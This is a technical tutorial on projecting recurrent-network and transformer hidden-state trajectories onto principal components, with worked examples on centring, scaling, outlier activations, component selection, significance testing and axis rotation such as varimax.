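# Principal component projections of hidden-state trajectories: how to make them, rotate them and read them

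## Hidden states, trajectories and principal components

Principal component projections of hidden-state trajectories are plots of a neural network's internal activity as it processes an input. Many networks compute in steps, and each step produces a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that the next step starts from. This list is the hidden state, and the sequence of lists is the trajectory. Researchers find the two or three directions along which the lists differ most, called the principal components, plot each list as a point against them, and join the points in order. The resulting curves can resemble the workings of an algorithm. For example, a point may slide along a line as evidence builds up, jump between corners that match stored memories, or go round a loop once for each cycle of the output. Neuroscientists make similar plots from recordings of many brain cells at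 once.

Principal component analysis (PCA), which Karl Pearson described in 1901, finds the directions. It is a short piece of linear algebra, and whether a plot supports a given reading depends a lot on what is included in the calculation.

### States and trajectories

The plainest case is a recurrent network, a network whose own activity feeds back into it at the next step. One equation describes it:

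h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t))

The vector h(t) is the hidden state at step t. It has one number for each of the network's units and holds everything the network retains from earlier inputs. The vector x(t) is the input at that step, for instance a code for one word of a sentence. Training sets the weights in the matrices W and U. To compute its next state, the network multiplies h(t) by W, adds x(t) multiplied by U, and applies f to the sum. The function f acts on each number separately, and typically squashes it into a range such as −1 to 1. Many recurrent networks use a more elaborate update, but Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, cover them all with the general form h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)).

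Another set of weights, the readout, turns the hidden state into an output. In *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) trained networks to sort texts into classes. Each network multiplies the hidden state after the last word by a matrix with one row per class, then picks the class with the highest result. Each row has as many entries as the hidden state, so it is a direction in the same space and can be drawn in the same plot.

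A hidden state is a point in a space with one axis per unit. As the inputs arrive, the network passes through h(1), h(2), h(3) and so on, and this ordered sequence of points is its trajectory.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also have trajectories, with layers taking the place of time steps. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) writes the update as h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l)), where l is the layer number. A transformer has one such vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the analyst must choose which to follow; *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) uses the final token of each prompt. Unlike a recurrent network, which applies the same W and f at every step, an ordinary transformer has different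 weights in each layer, so the update rule changes along the trajectory. A looped model, which sends its state through the same block of layers repeatedly, applies the same rule on every pass, and its trajectory runs from pass to pass.

"Trajectory" can also refer to a network's path through training. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), each point of a trajectory is a whole network at one moment of its training, represented by the network's predictions. The weights change along this kind of trajectory, whereas they stay fixed along a hidden-state trajectory.

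Neuroscientists were applying PCA to the joint activity of many cells by 2005, and much of the current practice came from them. Sussillo and Barak, writing from neuroscience departments, plotted the activity of trained recurrent networks on its first three principal components in *Opening the Black Box* (2012), and *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) explicitly applies a neuroscientific approach to language models. PCA also came to hidden states by another route. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), Elman had already traced sentences through the principal components of a network with 70 hidden units, trained to predict the next word.

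### From states to components

Elman's procedure is still the usual one. He froze the trained weights, ran the training sentences through the network, saved the hidden state after every word, and computed the eigenvectors of the saved states' covariance matrix.

The saved states go into the state matrix X, with one row per state and one column per unit. When there are many runs, all their rows go into the same matrix. *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks* describes an analysis that starts with an array of trials by time by neurons, flattens trials and time into one list of rows, and afterwards returns the results to their original shape so that each condition has its curve again. Flattening discards the information about which row followed which, and the order returns only when the analyst connects the points in sequence.

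Next comes centring. Subtract from each column its mean, so that the cloud of states sits around the origin, and write Xc for the result. With n rows, the covariance matrix is

C = XcᵀXc / n

Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit, and its off-diagonal entries measure how far two units rise and fall together.

Now take any direction v of length 1. The variance of the states along it is vᵀCv, and the first principal component is the v that makes this number as large as possible. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive what such a v must satisfy:

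C v = λ v

So v is an eigenvector of C, which means that multiplying v by C scales it without changing its direction. The scaling factor λ, called the eigenvalue, equals the variance along v, because vᵀCv = λvᵀv = λ. The first component is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Each later component is the direction of largest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier components.

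The entries of v are its loadings, one for each unit. The score of a state on the component is (h − mean) · v, the state's coordinate along v. The explained variance of a component is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Jolliffe and Cadima use "principal component" for the column of scores and find it confusing when people apply the term to the direction. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, uses it for the direction, as do most people who plot networks.

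In practice most software skips the covariance matrix and computes a singular value decomposition, which factors the centred table directly:

Xc = A S Vᵀ

The columns of V are the components, S is a diagonal matrix of singular values, and the product A S holds the scores. The variance along a component is its singular value squared, divided by n. The number of states limits how many components can have any variance. A single prompt passing through the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, gives about a dozen states of 768 numbers each. Twelve centred points span at most eleven directions, so at most eleven components have any variance.

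### Four states by hand

Suppose a network has two units, f leaves its argument unchanged, W has the rows (−0.72, 1.46) and (−1.04, 0.72), and a constant input contributes (2.6, 13.2) at every step. If the network starts at (2, 4), the first unit becomes −0.72 × 2 + 1.46 × 4 + 2.6 = 7, and the second becomes −1.04 × 2 + 0.72 × 4 + 13.2 = 14. The next two states are (18, 16) and (13, 6). The network then returns to (2, 4), so it repeats these four states forever.

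The mean of the four points is (10, 10). After centring, the squares in the first column add up to 146, those in the second to 104, and the products of the two columns to 72. Dividing by four gives a covariance matrix with rows (36.5, 18) and (18, 26). Its eigenvalues solve λ² − 62.5λ + 625 = 0, so they are 50 and 12.5. For λ = 50, 13.5 times the first loading must equal 18 times the second, so a unit eigenvector is (0.8, 0.6). The perpendicular direction, (−0.6, 0.8), is an eigenvector for λ = 12.5.

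| State | Activations | Centred | Score on PC1 | Score on PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(0) | (2, 4) | (−8, −6) | −10 | 0 |
| h(1) | (7, 14) | (−3, 4) | 0 | 5 |
| h(2) | (18, 16) | (8, 6) | 10 | 0 |
| h(3) | (13, 6) | (3, −4) | 0 | −5 |

The first score of h(0), for instance, is −8 × 0.8 − 6 × 0.6 = −10. The first component explains 50 / 62.5, or 80 per cent, of the variance, and the second explains the other 20 per cent. The singular values are √200 and √50, about 14.1 and 7.1, and dividing their squares by four gives the eigenvalues.

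### What PCA guarantees

Keeping only the first few components moves each state to the nearest point of the flat space they span, called the component subspace. PCA is worth using because no other flat space of the same dimension gives a smaller total of squared distances between the states and their replacements. In the example, keeping only PC1 leaves h(0) and h(2) where they are and moves h(1) and h(3) 5 units each to the centre. The total squared error is 50 and the average is 12.5, which equals the eigenvalue of the discarded component. Keeping unit 1 and replacing unit 2 by its mean would give a total squared error of 104.

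The error equals the eigenvalue only if both are calculated with the same divisor. In *Beyond Explained Variance*, Marchetti (2026) divides the covariance by n − 1 and the error by n, then equates the two. The resulting discrepancy is about one per cent for the paper's 88 fossil teeth, but it would be a third for four states. The percentages of explained variance are the same with either divisor.

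PCA also makes the scores on different components uncorrelated, but uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other. In the table, the two columns of scores have a correlation of zero, yet any state that scores 10 on PC1 must score 0 on PC2. Shlens gives a passenger on a Ferris wheel as a case where PCA fails. The wheel's angle alone describes the whole motion, but PCA does not recover it because the angle is not a weighted sum of the position coordinates. Similarly, the four states' place in the cycle is a single variable, but PCA spreads it over two components.

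PCA does not use the time order of the states. Shuffling the rows of the state matrix leaves the covariance, loadings and explained variance unchanged. Order does affect the trajectory drawn through the points. Swapping the last two of the four points changes it from a loop around the centre to a zigzag.

PCA doesn't take the network's outputs into account either. Suppose the readout weights are (−0.6, 0.8). The output then runs 2, 7, 2, −3, and depends entirely on the component with 20 per cent of the variance. With readout weights of (0.8, 0.6), the output would depend entirely on the other component, but the PCA would be identical. A component can also have a large share of the variance without being enough to predict what the network does next. For example, h(1) and h(3) have the same score on PC1, but h(1) leads to h(2) and h(3) leads to h(0). Shlens lists the idea that large variance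 marks important structure as one of PCA's assumptions, and calls it strong and sometimes incorrect.

The states also don't show what caused them. Suppose a second network has W equal to zero and an input that changes at every step, moving the state to (7, 14), then (18, 16), then (13, 6), then (2, 4). This network has no memory, but its state matrix is identical to that of the first. No analysis of the states alone could distinguish the two networks, however much variance the plot explains.

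High percentages from real networks need the same care. Maheswaranathan and colleagues pooled the hidden states from 1,000 test reviews and found that the top two or three components held about 90 per cent of the variance, while the states of untrained networks spread over many more dimensions. For artificial texts in three classes, Aitken and colleagues found over 97 per cent in two components, with the trajectories filling an equilateral triangle. Both results show where the states lie. The triangle is informative because the readout vectors, drawn in the same plane, line up with its corners, and that evidence came from the output weights, not from PCA.

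### Two meanings of rotation

"Rotation" has two unrelated meanings in this literature, and both often turn up in discussions of the same plot.

Elman describes PCA as "a rotation of the axes", and in the example it rotates the two unit axes by about 37 degrees to line them up with the components. The analyst may then rotate the component axes again, within the subspace they span, to look for directions that are easier to interpret. A further rotation of 45 degrees would change the scores of h(0) from (−10, 0) to about (−7.1, 7.1), but it would not change the state itself or its distance from any other state.

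In rotational dynamics, the states turn around a centre over time. This also happens in the example, where the point moves a quarter of the way round its loop at every step, and two applications of W carry any centred state to the point exactly opposite. Sussillo and Barak describe a trained network of 200 units that produces sine waves at any of 51 frequencies, and its states follow a closed orbit for each frequency. Neuroscientists first reported such motion in the motor cortex. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* also reports it in a trained recurrent network, using jPCA, a method that searches for planes in which states rotate.

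Turning the axes can neither create nor remove rotational dynamics, since the points still go round in the same order. Only the apparent direction of travel can change. If v is an eigenvector then so is −v, and Jolliffe and Cadima point out that the signs of loadings and scores are therefore arbitrary. The loop in the example runs clockwise with the signs in the table, but another program might flip one component, and the same loop would then appear to run anticlockwise.

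## Preparing the states and choosing components

Before running PCA, the analyst decides which hidden states go into the state matrix, which mean to subtract and whether to rescale the units. Afterwards, the analyst decides how many components to keep and which ones to plot. Any of these choices can change the picture completely, even though the network stays the same.

### Which states to stack

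PCA gives every row of the state matrix the same weight, so the components mostly describe the states that are most numerous and most spread out. Suppose a network takes 20 steps to reach a decision and then holds its answer for 80. If PCA is fit to all 100 steps, four fifths of the rows come from the holding period, and the first components will mainly separate the states in which the network holds different answers. Those components are useful for studying how the network stores its answer, but to study how it reaches that answer, it makes more sense to fit PCA to the first 20 steps. Fitting PCA to only the final states ignores the path to them, so a large detour along the way can be invisible in the plot.

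Averaging repeated runs reduces noise, but it also blurs anything that happens at different times in different runs. If every run jumps from 0 to 1 at its own moment, the average climbs gradually, although no single run does. In *Uncertainties in Signal Recovery from Heterogeneous and Convoluted Time Series*, Legenkaia, Bourdieu and Monasson (2024) calculated that, when PCA is applied to noisy data, variation between runs makes the trajectory harder to reconstruct but the underlying directions easier to find, presumably because the states then spread further along them. This is a reason to fit the axes to single runs, even if the plot then shows averages. They also describe the known result that PC1 comes out at right angles to the true direction when the signal varies too little compared with the noise. The signal has to be stronger when there are many units and few time steps. This limit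 matters most for brain recordings and for networks that run with added noise.

With several layers, networks or conditions, the analyst can fit PCA to each one separately or to all of them together. Separate fits give each set its own best axes, but the plots are hard to compare because a score of 5 on PC1 refers to a different direction in each. A joint fit makes the plots comparable, but the shared axes can miss most of the variance in one set even when they capture most of the pooled variance. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) follows tokens through the 13 successive hidden states of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using one set of 16 components for all depths. These components capture 82.7 per cent of the pooled variance, but at individual depths they capture 12 per cent at the start, 79 per cent in the middle and 52 per cent at the output.

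Axes fitted to one set of states can also be reused for another. Kabayama, Komuro and colleagues (2025), in *Attractor-merging Crises and Intermittency in Reservoir Computing*, studied a random network of 1,000 units that can settle into either of two separate patterns of activity, which merge when one parameter increases. They computed the first three components just before the merger and plotted the later states on the same axes. Because the axes are fixed, any change in such a plot must come from the states. But the old axes will hide any movement in a new direction, so it is worth checking how much of the later states' variance those axes capture.

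### Which mean to subtract

The default is to subtract each unit's overall mean. The four states in the worked example have mean (10, 10). Without centring, the matrix XᵀX / n has rows (136.5, 118) and (118, 126), and its first eigenvector is about (0.72, 0.69). The first component then appears to explain 95 per cent of the total, compared with 80 per cent after centring. But it points almost exactly from the origin to the mean, so most of that 95 per cent only reflects where the states lie on average.

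Overall centring does not remove differences in level between groups of rows. In *Evaluating Neural Data Tokenizers* (2026), each row is one brain cell's activity over one second, with a column for every millisecond. The first and largest component has nearly the same weight at every millisecond, so a row's score on it measures the cell's average firing rate in that window, not the timing of its activity.

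A shift between groups can also hide a trajectory. For example, the example network could have a third unit that is 0 in task A and 40 in task B, while the other two units go round the same loop in both tasks. If both tasks have equally many rows, the third unit has a variance of 400, against 50 and 12.5 along the two axes of the loop. PC1 then separates the tasks and has 86 per cent of the variance, PC2 is the long axis of the loop, with 11 per cent, and PC3 is the short axis, with 3 per cent. A plot of PC1 against PC2 shows two parallel line segments and no loop.

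Subtracting each task's own mean restores the loop, with the original shares of 80 and 20 per cent. *Neural Data Needs Semantic Tokenization* (2026) similarly subtracts each session's mean before comparing states across 243 recording sessions. The offset is a nuisance there, but in the example it encodes which task the network is doing, and subtracting it would remove that information from the plot. Per-condition centring is therefore reasonable for studying what happens within a condition, but harmful for studying how the network distinguishes conditions.

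Another option is to subtract, at every time step, the average over all runs or conditions. This removes movement they share, such as a common response to the start of a trial, and is a usual step before jPCA. It can also create apparent movement. If one run stays at 0 while another moves from 0 to 10, their average moves from 0 to 5, so after the subtraction the first run moves from 0 to −5.

For language models, each token's mean state can also be subtracted. Two states may differ mainly because their input tokens differ, and a study of halting discussed later subtracts each symbol's mean state for this reason. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* instead averages each token's states over all its occurrences and analyses only those averages. Either result could accurately be described as a PCA of hidden states, even though the second analysis keeps only what the first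 removes.

### Units on different scales

PCA depends on the scale of each unit. If we multiply unit 1 of the two-unit example by ten and adjust the weights so that the network computes the same outputs, the covariance matrix has rows (3650, 180) and (180, 26). PC1 is now about (0.999, 0.05), almost exactly unit 1, and it explains 99.5 per cent of the variance. The states still go round a loop, but on axes with equal scales the loop looks like a line.

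Dividing each unit by its standard deviation removes the difference. Both versions of the network then have a correlation of 0.58 between the units, and the components hold 79 and 21 per cent of the variance. However, a unit that hardly varies now counts as much as the one that varies most, so its small fluctuations can shape the components. For any two positively correlated units, standardising also fixes the axes in advance, with PC1 always (0.71, 0.71).

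If every unit has the same bounded range, such as −1 to 1, differences in variance are probably informative, and there is a good case for keeping them. The case is weaker for a transformer's residual stream, where a few units can grow far larger than the rest. Analysts sometimes go further and whiten the data, rescaling the components themselves to equal variance, but full whitening leaves no largest component to plot.

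### Very large activations in language models

Transformers have both problems, with a few dominant units and a small group of displaced states. At certain tokens, usually the first, a handful of units take enormous values, called massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them mainly to the feed-forward part of a layer, and reports that activations at these tokens reach hundreds or even thousands of times the level at others. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the first position is so prone to this because its token can attend only to itself. The attention block therefore applies the same fixed linear map to it in every prompt, and this map pushes the state towards the direction that triggers the growth. In nearly all the models tested, massive activations appeared at the first position whatever the token was. Periods and newlines can also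 produce them when attention heads focus on the token itself.

A few distant states can dominate PCA. If a fraction p of the states sits at a distance D from the rest, the shift adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance. If one token in 128 is 100 times as far out as a typical token, it adds about 78 times the variance of all the other states together, so PC1 accounts for roughly 99 per cent of the total variance.

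Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect in middle layers of ten language models and found 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance on PC1. They then refitted PCA without the first token of each text, and again without any special tokens, such as the marker that many models place at the start. For texts of up to 128 tokens, PC1 had these shares:

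| Model | All tokens | Without first token | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

For GPT-2, one token per text accounts for nearly all of PC1. For Qwen, dropping that token changes almost nothing, because large activations also occur at other tokens. The tokeniser matters too. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without its usual start marker, PC1 still explained 91 per cent of the variance after they dropped the first token. Looking for the outliers directly is therefore safer than assuming where they are.

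One way is to remove states that are much longer than the median. In an early layer of another Qwen model, Qwen3-8B-Base, excluding the 0.8 per cent of states that were more than five times the median length cut PC1's share of the variance from 99.7 to 2.9 per cent. Cutoffs of 10 and 20 times the median gave the same result. But in a late layer, the cutoff of 20 removed nothing and PC1's share stayed at 75 per cent, so the analyst needs to check that the filter has removed some states.

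PC1's share of the variance also varies with depth and text length. In Pythia-1.4B, it was about 93 per cent in a middle layer and 11 per cent in the last. In Pythia-160M, it fell from 88 per cent with pieces of 128 tokens to 67 per cent with 512 and 33 per cent with about 2,000. This drop would be expected if the outliers make up a smaller fraction of the states in longer pieces. An analyst could easily mistake any of these differences for a change in how the model computes.

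Leaving these states out of the fit means that the remaining states alone determine the axes. The model may well use the excluded states, so leaving them out does not imply that they are unimportant. The plot can still include them, or a note can give their positions.

### How many components to keep

The simplest rule is to keep enough components to reach a set share of the variance, such as 90 or 95 per cent. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) measures how many dimensions a network uses by counting the components needed to reach a threshold close to 100 per cent. The threshold is arbitrary, and one large component can reach it alone. For example, Delisle and Tan report that sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's states from a small set of learned directions, explained 99.96 per cent of the variance for Qwen-2.5-7B but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1.

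A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in decreasing order. The analyst looks for an elbow, where the steep drop levels off, and keeps the components before it. This works well when the eigenvalues have an obvious gap, but often the plot has several bends or none. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, calls the rule subjective.

The participation ratio avoids the need for a threshold. It is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares:

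PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If K components have equal variance and the rest have none, PR equals K. The loop of four states has eigenvalues of 50 and 12.5, so PR = 62.5² / (2500 + 156.25) = 1.47, which is between the values for a line (1) and an evenly filled plane (2). With the task unit added, the eigenvalues are 400, 50 and 12.5. PR falls to 1.32, even though the states now occupy three dimensions instead of two, because one direction has most of the variance.

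In language models this sensitivity is extreme. With all tokens included, PC1 holds 96.7 per cent of the variance in GPT-2's states, so PR cannot exceed 1.07, however the rest is distributed. Without the first token, no component holds more than 3.9 per cent, so PR must be at least 25. A claim that a model's states are low-dimensional could therefore depend on whether the first token of each text is included.

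Goudar and Buonomano (2017), in *Encoding Sensory and Motor Patterns as Time-Invariant Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured the participation ratio of trajectories in a recurrent network that receives spoken digits as input. When the input was very strong, the trajectories were about as low-dimensional as the sound itself, whether or not the network had been trained. A low participation ratio may therefore reflect the input more than anything the network has learned.

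None of these measures says whether a component is larger than chance would produce. Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, addresses that question. In the common version that Dobriban studies, the steps are:

1. Compute the singular values of the centred state matrix.
2. Shuffle the entries within each column, using a different random order for every column, and compute the singular values again.
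3. Repeat the shuffling many times, and take a high percentile, often the 95th, of the largest singular value, of the second largest, and so on.
4. Keep PC1 if its singular value exceeds the percentile for the largest, then test PC2 against the percentile for the second, and stop at the first failure.

Each column needs its own shuffle because reordering whole rows leaves PCA unchanged. Shuffling the columns separately keeps each unit's variance but destroys its correlation with other units. Parallel analysis discards a component that consists of a single high-variance unit, because the shuffled tables produce an equally large component.

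Dobriban proved that parallel analysis reliably keeps large components when there are many units and each component involves more than a few of them, but it can miss smaller components. In older simulations that *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) cites, about 65 per cent of the method's mistakes were keeping too many components. The proof assumes that the rows are independent samples, but successive states of a network are not independent.

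### Why correlation in time matters

Each state of a trajectory is usually close to the one before, so a thousand steps hold much less information than a thousand independent samples. In *Asymptotic Theory of Principal Component Analysis for Time Series Data*, Zhang and Tong (2020) derived how much estimated eigenvalues vary around their true values for time series. For independent samples from a normal distribution, an eigenvalue λ has a sampling variance of about 2λ² / n. For a time series, their formula multiplies this variance by the sum of the squared autocorrelations at all lags, positive and negative.

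Suppose the correlation of a score with its own past is 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two, and so on. The sum of the squared correlations over all lags, positive and negative, is then (1 + 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 9.5. For estimating the eigenvalue, 1,000 steps therefore give about as much information as 105 independent samples.

Shuffling the columns removes this correlation as well as the correlation between units, which makes the test too lenient. For 100 unrelated units of variance 1, recorded for 1,000 independent steps, the largest eigenvalue that arises by chance is about 1.7. If every unit instead has the autocorrelation just described, the largest eigenvalue is a little above 4, according to random-matrix theory. Parallel analysis would compare this eigenvalue with a threshold near 1.7 and keep PC1, along with several later components, even though the units are unrelated.

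A fairer null preserves each unit's pattern over time. For example, the analyst can shift each unit's series by a separate random number of steps, wrapping the end round to the beginning. This breaks the alignment between units but keeps nearly all of each unit's autocorrelation. It suits long, steady recordings better than short runs that start in one place and end in another, because wrapping such a run creates an artificial jump. Even then, passing the test shows only that units vary together, not that a curve in the plot is meaningful. Random walks also put most of their variance on a few components.

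Zhang and Tong found in simulations that dependence over time made little difference to inferences about the share of variance a component explains, but a large difference to inferences about its loadings. The result for variance shares may not carry over to hidden states, because their theory covers a fixed number of variables and an increasingly long series, whereas networks often have as many units as there are recorded steps. The result for loadings is a reason to interpret individual loadings with care. Where there are many runs, one can check how stable the loadings are by resampling whole runs and repeating the PCA. Resampling single steps would treat neighbouring states as independent and make the loadings look too stable.

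### Which components to plot

Most plots show PC1 against PC2, but these can miss the feature being studied, so there can be good reason to look at later components too. The language model in *Fresh in memory* (2025) learned two sets of information one after the other. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the hidden states) could classify items by set, but the two sets overlapped completely on PC1 and PC2. These components held less than 7 and 6 per cent of the variance respectively, and the first ten together held less than 30 per cent.

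Goudar and Buonomano trained a network of 2,100 units to receive a spoken digit and then produce it as handwriting. They fitted one PCA to the trajectories of the trained network and its untrained version, for all of one speaker's utterances of "six" and "eight". They plotted PCs 1 to 3 for the writing phase but PCs 2 to 4 for the listening phase, because PC1 captured features common to both digits.

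This choice seems legitimate. The plot was meant to show how the network separates the digits, and a component that is the same for both digits cannot show that. They also measured distances between trajectories in the full state space, which requires no choice of components, and found that training brought utterances of the same digit closer together while different digits stayed far apart. A reader can't judge from PCs 2 to 4 how large this separation is compared with the movement the digits share. Printing PC1's share of the variance beside the plot would help.

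In *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades*, Smith, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked beyond the first three components. They trained a five-layer recurrent network to compare images of handwritten digits with labels. On PCs 1 to 3, the average trajectories for matching images and labels formed closed loops, but the ten digits were not separate. The trajectories also formed loops on PCs 4 to 6, where the digits did separate. The researchers say they chose these components for their stronger representations. To support the choice, they trained decoders to identify the digit from three neighbouring components at a time. The decoders did well on PCs 4 to 6, and their accuracy fell to chance beyond PC20.

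The loops appear in both sets of components, so they don't depend on this choice, but the separation does. Because the digit labels guided the selection, the clear groups in the plot illustrate the decoding result but aren't further evidence for it. The plot also doesn't show that digit identity is a dominant feature of the states, since the three largest components hardly reflect it.

The risk grows when the analyst searches for an attractive shape without a stated criterion. Ten components form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. If each pair had a 1 per cent chance of producing a convincing ring or cluster from meaningless data, and the pairs were independent, the chance of finding at least one would be 36 per cent with ten components and 85 per cent with twenty. Real pairs are not independent, because they share components, but the number of pairs tried still matters. A reader who sees only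 the chosen pair can't know how many the analyst tried.

With enough runs, the cleanest solution is to fit and choose the components on half of them and plot the other half on the same axes. A shape that came from the search will usually fade in the second half, but a shape that all smooth data produce will remain. The analyst can also run the entire search on null data and count how often it finds something equally good. Testing only the chosen pair against the null would leave out the effect of the search.

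Showing the other components also helps. *Transformers learn factored representations* plots every successive pair from PC1 and PC2 to PC11 and PC12. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025), which examines how a model represents numbers written in binary, PC3 follows the balance between the even and odd bit positions, PC4 follows a weighted contrast between positions, and PC5 and PC6 have no clean interpretation. Reporting PC5 and PC6 shows readers that the interpretations of PC3 and PC4 came from a search in which some components made no sense.

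## Rotating the axes of a component subspace

Keeping six components fixes a six-dimensional subspace but not the axes used to describe it. The principal components are one set of perpendicular axes, but infinitely many other sets span the same subspace, and some may be far easier to interpret. All of them fit the states equally well, so the analyst needs a further assumption to choose one, and the meaning of the chosen axes depends on whether that assumption holds.

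### What a rotation changes

Let Z be the table of scores, with one row per state and one column per kept component, and let P be the table of loadings, with one row per unit. PCA approximates the centred states by ZPᵀ. Now take any orthogonal matrix R, which is one that satisfies RRᵀ = I. Multiplying by R turns the axes, and may flip some of them, without stretching anything. The new scores are ZR, the new directions are PR, and

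(ZR)(PR)ᵀ = Z R Rᵀ Pᵀ = Z Pᵀ

Rotating the axes within the subspace does not change the approximation, the subspace itself, the distances between states or the total variance. Anything computed from these, such as the participation ratio, also stays the same.

Rotation does change how the variance is split among the axes. If the scores a and b on two components have variances 9 and 1, turning the axes by 45 degrees gives new scores (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. Each has a variance of (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Their covariance is (1 − 9)/2 = −4, so their correlation is −0.8, and a state's score on one axis now largely predicts its score on the other. PC1 had 90 per cent of the variance, but the new axes have 50 per cent each, so neither ranks first. PCA's percentages are therefore wrong as labels for the rotated axes.

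An analyst who cares more about uncorrelated scores can divide each score by its standard deviation before rotating. The new scores stay uncorrelated at any angle, but their directions are no longer perpendicular. In the example, the directions in which the state moves as each new score changes are only about 37 degrees apart. Hannachi, Jolliffe and Stephenson (2007), in *Empirical orthogonal functions and related techniques in atmospheric science*, point out that no rotation keeps both properties, apart from trivial ones such as reordering the axes. The exception is when the variances are equal, in which case PCA does not determine a unique set of axes.

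### Near-equal eigenvalues

If two components have exactly the same variance, every rotation in their plane gives uncorrelated scores with that same variance, so PCA does not define a unique pair of axes. This happens, for example, when states are evenly spaced around a circle. When the variances are only nearly equal, PCA does define the axes, but small chance differences in the sample determine their directions.

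Climate scientists have long experience of this problem, because they apply PCA to maps of pressure and temperature under the name of empirical orthogonal functions. Their usual rule comes from a 1982 paper by Gerald North and colleagues. As Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, restate it, the sampling error of an eigenvalue is about

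Δλ ≈ λ √(2/N)

where N is the number of independent states. If this error is as large as the gap to the next eigenvalue, the two components are not separately meaningful. With eigenvalues of 5.0 and 4.8 and 200 independent states, the error is 5.0 × 0.1 = 0.5 and the gap is 0.2, so the individual axes are arbitrary. Hannachi and colleagues treat one error on either side as a 95 per cent confidence interval, but for normally distributed data it is one standard error, which covers the true value only about 68 per cent of the time. A gap slightly larger than the error is therefore weak evidence.

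Quadrelli and colleagues also derive how far the axis itself is likely to be off. If ρ is the smaller eigenvalue divided by the larger, the typical angle between the estimated and the true axis, within the plane of the two components, is

(1/√N) × √ρ / (1 − ρ)

in radians. For variances of 9 and 1 and 200 states, this is about 1.5 degrees. For 5.0 and 4.8 it comes to almost 100 degrees. The formula only holds for small angles, so a result like that means the data don't determine the axis at all. Getting the error down to 10 degrees would take about 20,000 independent states. When the gap between the eigenvalues is only just larger than the sampling error, the axis is still typically off by roughly 40 degrees. Quadrelli and colleagues ask for a gap of about twice the sampling error, which brings the angle down to about 20 degrees.

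When successive states are correlated, N is smaller than the number of rows. At the correlation of 0.9 per step used earlier, 200 steps count as about 21 independent states. The error on the eigenvalue of 5.0 then grows to about 1.5, and even the axis for the pair 9 and 1 becomes uncertain by almost 5 degrees.

The axes have sampling error even when the network runs without noise. The covariance of a given set of states is then exact, but other inputs would have given other states, so the error matters when the analyst wants to describe the network and not just those particular runs. Resampling whole runs, as for the loadings, shows how far the axes move.

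When two components have nearly equal eigenvalues, the plane they span can be well determined even if their individual axes aren't, provided the third eigenvalue is clearly smaller. Gille, in *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, advises treating such components as a coupled pair. In practice, that means plotting them together and comparing planes between networks, for example by their principal angles, instead of matching one network's PC1 with another's.

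### Why distinct components can still mix causes

Even when well-separated eigenvalues fix the axes, the axes may not correspond to anything separate in the network. *Empirical Orthogonal Functions* (Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues, 2009) gives an example that is easily adapted to hidden units. Suppose unit 1 carries a signal x, unit 3 carries an unrelated signal z, and unit 2 carries −x − z, where x and z each have a variance of 1. The eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0, so PC1 has 75 per cent of the variance and PC2 has the rest. PC1 points along (1, −2, 1) and PC2 along (1, 0, −1). Both components mix the two signals, since the scores on PC1 are proportional to x + z and those on PC2 to x − z.

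So both components mix the two signals, and more data would not separate them. Rotating the axes cannot separate them completely either, because x moves the state along (1, −1, 0) and z moves it along (0, −1, 1). These directions are 60 degrees apart, and the axes have to be perpendicular. But if the analyst first scales the scores to a variance of 1, they become (x + z)/√2 and (x − z)/√2, and a 45-degree rotation recovers x and z. The analyst still needs a way to find this angle without already knowing x and z.

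### Varimax

Varimax, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser published in 1958, looks for axes that each involve few units. With p units, and with bⱼₖ as the loading of unit j on rotated axis k, it chooses the rotation R that maximises

V(R) = Σₖ [ (1/p) Σⱼ bⱼₖ⁴ − ((1/p) Σⱼ bⱼₖ²)² ]

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings on one axis. It is large when a few loadings are large and the rest are close to zero. Because each direction has length 1, the second term is the same for every rotation, so varimax maximises the sum of the fourth powers of the loadings.

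For example, two components over four units might have loadings (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Rotating them by 45 degrees changes the loadings to (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71), and raises the sum of their fourth powers from 0.5 to 1. An analyst would describe the original components as "all four units" and "units 1 and 2 against units 3 and 4". The rotated axes show two groups of units, which is simpler and may be closer to how the network works.

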